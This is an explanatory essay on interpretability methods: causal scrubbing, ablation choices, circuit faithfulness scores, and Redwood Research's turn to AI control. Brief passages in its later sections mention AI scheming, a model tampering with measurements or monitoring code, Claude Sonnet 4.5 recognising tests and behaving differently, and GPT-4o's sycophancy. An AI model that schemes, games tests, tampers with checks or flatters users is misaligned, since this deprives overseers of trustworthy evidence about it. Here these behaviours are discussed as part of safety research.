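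Unnatural states can produce false passes as well as false failures. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal states outside their natural distribution. In synthetic examples, an intervention switched on a hidden pathway that plays no part in normal operation, and the output still seemed to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examines when this happens in a realistic model, by taking a pretrained network and adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The researchers then know which interventions mislead, and can score methods for detecting them.

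Some apparent failures of resampling come from judging it against the wrong circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero, but did poorly when it resampled them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the difference to what had been counted as correct. In one of the transformers, the supposedly correct circuit contained a connection that the model uses only for the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces this information with an identical copy and the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zeroing removes the information. When Miller and colleagues counted only the connections that matter under resampling, ACDC and two rival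 methods all recovered both circuits perfectly.

They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher can replace activations with zeros to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 Small predicts that a name should come next, but should replace them with averages to take that mechanism for granted and study how the model selects the right name.

This makes published scores hard to compare. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The original study of the indirect-object circuit replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Removing individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, while resampling or ablating at every position in the text tended to lower it. Some combinations of these choices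 gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Even under a single procedure, scores varied greatly between prompts, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so averaging can hide errors in a real language model, as it did in the sum example.

An experiment in Yavuz (2026), *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, supports Redwood's original argument against setting activations to zero. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those values hardly change from one question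 to the next. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, and there was no evidence that they carry information about a particular city. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the model stores its answer in them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the different ablations on a single scale. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. For a given neuron, let *m* be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and Δ the change from the original statement to its partner. Replacing the activation with a value *v* then amounts to a dose of

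λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal activation, at 0 it carries no information about which statement it received, and at −1 it has the activation for the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, *m* is 3 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, well beyond the 0 that removes the signal and the −1 that reverses it. Resampling gives a dose near 1 if the other input is also true and near −1 if it is false. Two researchers who both report "ablating" this neuron may therefore have done very different things to it.

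The dose matters because other parts of the network respond to it. Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later components in four language models, and for 68 of them the contribution to the answer changed linearly as the dose went from 1 to −1. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which oppose the main signal, but less strongly as it weakens. Earlier researchers had seen components appear to compensate after an ablation and called this self-repair. On this account, the counterweights were opposing the signal all along, and the ablation only reduced their opposition. The performance lost in an ablation therefore combines the removed part's contribution with the weakening of whatever opposed it, which is another reason not to read a middling score as the share of a mechanism that a hypothesis has captured.

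### Can only one explanation pass?

One way to avoid interpreting percentages is to ask narrower yes-or-no questions. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned researchers' claims about circuits into formal statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. One test is for minimality, meaning that a circuit contains no unnecessary connections. A circuit that predicts text in Python documentation passed it. For two circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model. Causal scrubbing does not penalise such surplus connections.

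Even a circuit without surplus parts may not be the only one that has the same effect. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first step ("Who is the main character?") usually made a model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. A few neurons were often enough. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This seemed to happen mostly when the model's confidence in its answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

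Two groups of neurons can each be sufficient without contradicting each other, because a network can have spare capacity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a deeper ambiguity, in which the competing explanations cannot all be right. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits within it reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also started from proposed algorithms and searched for neurons that might carry them out. Different algorithms could each get a perfect score for interchange intervention accuracy, the measure used by Geiger and colleagues, and the same algorithm could fit in several different places.

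Méloux and colleagues did not run causal scrubbing, whose simultaneous swaps might have eliminated some of these candidate explanations. But the method has no rule for choosing among any that remain, and larger networks have too many candidates to list. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could demand stricter or more varied evidence, or could stop expecting a single true explanation and ask only that an explanation let them predict or control what the network does.

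## Why did Redwood stop working on interpretability, and who disagreed?

In December 2022, Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work and was optimistic about using it on larger models. A few months later, Redwood stopped working on interpretability, largely because its explanations had scored so badly.

### What Redwood had planned

The authors had three direct uses in mind. Researchers could check their own explanations, which would matter most if a large interpretability project came just before the release of a very powerful model. A program could search automatically for high-scoring explanations. AI systems could learn to write explanations that score well and that people can understand.

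But much of the authors' interest was in explanations that nobody would have to understand. Suppose a weak model that its developers trust and a strong model that they don't trust take similar actions. If a program could find an explanation for each model's action, the structure of the two explanations might reveal that the strong model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. This use would still be possible even if much of the computation in a powerful AI was too complex for people to follow, which the authors already thought might be true.

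In January 2023 Redwood ran REMIX (the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), which brought in 30 to 50 people, mostly junior, to apply its interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing. One of the authors later recalled that the team had already begun to realise around November 2022, when the causal scrubbing experiments started, that all its explanations were substantially incomplete.

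By spring 2023 Redwood was moving away from the work and planned to give it no more than about another six months. Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, says only that the decision came "a few months" after causal scrubbing. Redwood turned to AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if a model is untrustworthy.

### A second look at the indirect-object circuit

One of the disappointing results concerned a circuit that Redwood's own researchers had found. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the correct name than the other name before converting the scores into probabilities. In their test, the circuit kept 87% of this difference.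 Variengien, who had helped find the circuit, tested it again with causal scrubbing.

The first experiment scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit but left the MLPs alone. MLPs are layers that process each position in the text separately, and the original study had not tried to explain them. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. The second, stricter experiment preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, and the figure fell to 22%.

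Results varied widely from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But Variengien used 100 prompts, so the uncertainty in each average is only about 6 points, and chance does not explain the drop from 87%.

Variengien suggested two causes: resampling does more damage here than replacing activations with averages, and causal scrubbing tests paths rather than whole heads. In the original test, the heads that copy the name could receive correct information from any other head in the circuit, even along a route the explanation did not include. Causal scrubbing cuts those routes. Variengien still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but he also thought that many more paths matter and that they have no short description. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation but did not make him seriously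 question the paper's claims.

### Shlegeris's review

On 2 January 2024 Shlegeris, speaking for himself and not the other authors, reviewed causal scrubbing in a comment under the Redwood Research post. He called it "a solid intellectual contribution" and thought it was still by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. He thought its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. He was glad that Redwood had left the field because of these results, and wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability at all. But he judged the overall impact to be low, because the results had not much influenced anyone else.

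He gave three reasons why few people had built on the method:

- It is moderately annoying to implement.
- It makes explanations look bad, so researchers have little incentive to get it working. Shlegeris thought the explanations looked bad because they were.
- Interpretability researchers don't concentrate on checking whether their explanations are faithful, and Redwood had not persuaded many of them that a low score reveals an important fault.

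A comment in the same thread supports the first reason. Someone from Redwood advised people to write their own version because using Redwood's software would probably be more trouble. This can't have been a great obstacle, however, since one reader built a limited version in a weekend. Shlegeris doubted that a simpler algorithm would have worked, because the aim was a single number for a whole explanation and he saw no way to get one without making all the swaps at once.

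The third reason is a criticism of Redwood as well as of the field. One of causal scrubbing's authors had publicly admitted not knowing what the scores meant, so other researchers had some excuse for not treating a middling score as a refutation.

A commenter who agreed with most of the review thought it understated how much people had used the method. The commenter had written a separate implementation to check published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), and found that the explanations held up quite well. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two of Stephen Casper's challenges, in which researchers had to work out what small trained networks were computing. The commenter also said that Erik Jenner was still doing closely related research.

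These examples are compatible with Shlegeris's main claim that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. Networks trained on modular arithmetic have a clean structure that an explanation can capture. His claim also doesn't rule out path patching and ACDC, the offshoots of causal scrubbing, which don't explain what each part computes. Thomas Kwa asked whether finding circuits in this way was hopeless too. Someone replied that Shlegeris probably meant only explanations that people can fully understand, but had no strong opinion about the rest.

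### The 99% argument

A month before the review, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt had debated these questions with Neel Nanda in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Nanda thought an explanation could be useful if it captured an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. Findings such as induction heads encouraged him because they showed that the inside of a language model is not simply a mess. The Redwood side replied that there are no induction heads, if the term means heads whose behaviour the induction hypothesis explains well.

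Nanda's best example of a component explained on ordinary text was a "copy suppression" head in GPT-2 Small, which lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss when they restricted it to this type of behaviour, but only 30–40% with a more specific explanation. The Redwood side did not think recovering 30–40% made an explanation complete, and suspected the standard should be closer to "many nines of reliability".

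The argument for such a high standard is that an explanation can score well without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than weaker models. The scale might run from 0% for a crude baseline that predicts each word from its general frequency to 100% for the full model. Most of the distance between them comes from grammar, common phrases and other regularities that weak models also learn. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, already gets most of the way from such a baseline to GPT-4.

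Suppose the baseline has a loss of 5.0 and the strong model has a loss of 2.0. An explanation that recovers 90% of the gap has a loss of 2.3. If a weaker model has a loss of 2.06, which closes 98% of the gap, it predicts text better than the explanation does. The explanation could then contain only knowledge that the weaker model shares, while the abilities that make the strong model dangerous could lie in the missing 10%.

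Greenblatt estimated that an explanation recovering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce that performance to the level of GPT-3.5, so researchers would need to explain about 99% to be sure of covering what was new in GPT-4. He called this a rough calculation and said he should check the numbers. He preferred to express an explanation's loss as the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss, because this would show how far the explanation falls short of the frontier.

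He also acknowledged that an explanation with a lower score might happen to include some of GPT-4's special abilities, though the score wouldn't show whether it did. The argument is therefore stronger against using average loss to measure safety than against partial explanations themselves. Causal scrubbing gives only a single number, so it can't show whether a 95% explanation misses the mechanism that matters while a 50% explanation contains it.

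Nanda called the argument compelling but did not accept the 99% threshold. He thought GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better at everything, so researchers could study those cases instead of explaining the whole model. He expected models to consist largely of "boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99% extraordinarily hard to reach on any network. He agreed that some goals require a nearly complete explanation. He thought researchers would need something like 99.9% to declare a model safe by listing all its features and finding no deceptive one.

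Greenblatt thought that the narrower approach would run into the same difficulty. He supposed that GPT-4 might solve 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 only 20%. An explanation good enough to solve 40% would be impressive, but writing one would mean explaining most of what goes into programming. The Redwood side proposed a related test in which researchers would use an explanation of a large model to improve a small one. They would pick a task where the large model was far better and try to close 80% of the gap between the two. Nanda was interested in the question but not very optimistic.

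The Redwood side also doubted that an explanation of a model, even a complete one, could rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. If the explanation leaves some components out, the scheming could be in those. A complete explanation would probably be a huge program whose steps make sense individually but interact in ways nobody can foresee. Finding evidence that a model does scheme could be much easier, because one convincing example would be enough.

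In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepted 99% as a reasonable everyday standard but was more hopeful. He argued that if a small set of variables almost completely determines some other part of a network, researchers can rule out every other influence on that part, which is useful progress even without a full explanation. Rohin Shah replied that searches for circuits already aim at this. He thought the main obstacle was that they fall short of 99% even for single behaviours unless the circuit becomes too large to be informative.

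### Judging interpretability by what it can do

Shlegeris eventually recommended that researchers who use a model's internals judge their methods by performance on practical tasks instead of by faithfulness. One of his examples was detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, later adopted a similar standard. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw interpretability as one safety tool among many. He explained how this had changed his team's research in a late 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses a long-term goal that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that resembles it, and uses success on that task to judge whether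 the research has produced anything useful. Researchers may still start by following their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that can test what they have found.

Much of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very long list. In early 2024 the team tried to make these reconstructions more accurate and interpretable, but Nanda felt he learned little from the work. The team learned more once it began asking what the technique could do. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

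His other main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly aligned in tests, but it had often recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from recognising that it was being tested, so they could measure its behaviour properly without a detailed account of how it recognised tests.

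In the 2023 dialogue, the Redwood side had urged Nanda to compare interpretability with simpler methods on useful tasks, and his team did so in its work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda credits these case studies, not Redwood's advice or causal scrubbing. He also did not share Shlegeris's regret about the field. He thinks interpretability researchers still have distinctive skills, such as working with activations and investigating why a model did something suspicious. For instance, if a model put a security flaw into important monitoring code, its developers would need to know whether it was confused or malicious.

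That kind of investigation still depends on the explanation being true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises this objection to tools that turn activations into written explanations. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, so a tool might report that a model was thinking about being tested when the activation contained no such thought. A practical task can expose this error only if someone already has another way to find out what the model was doing.

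A broader defence of interpretability came from Stanford, where the work on causal abstraction began. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argued that people should not dismiss a field because its current methods fall short, since neural networks once seemed a dead end too. He added that networks are closed systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living organisms, which biologists have not given up on. Potts also credited interpretability with practical improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. This is good evidence for Nanda's view that partial explanations can be useful, because the textbook account of induction heads recovered only 35% in Redwood's test.

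On safety, Potts conceded much of the sceptics' case. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed this by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find the cause. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expected such tests to start failing as the stakes rose and situations became more adversarial.
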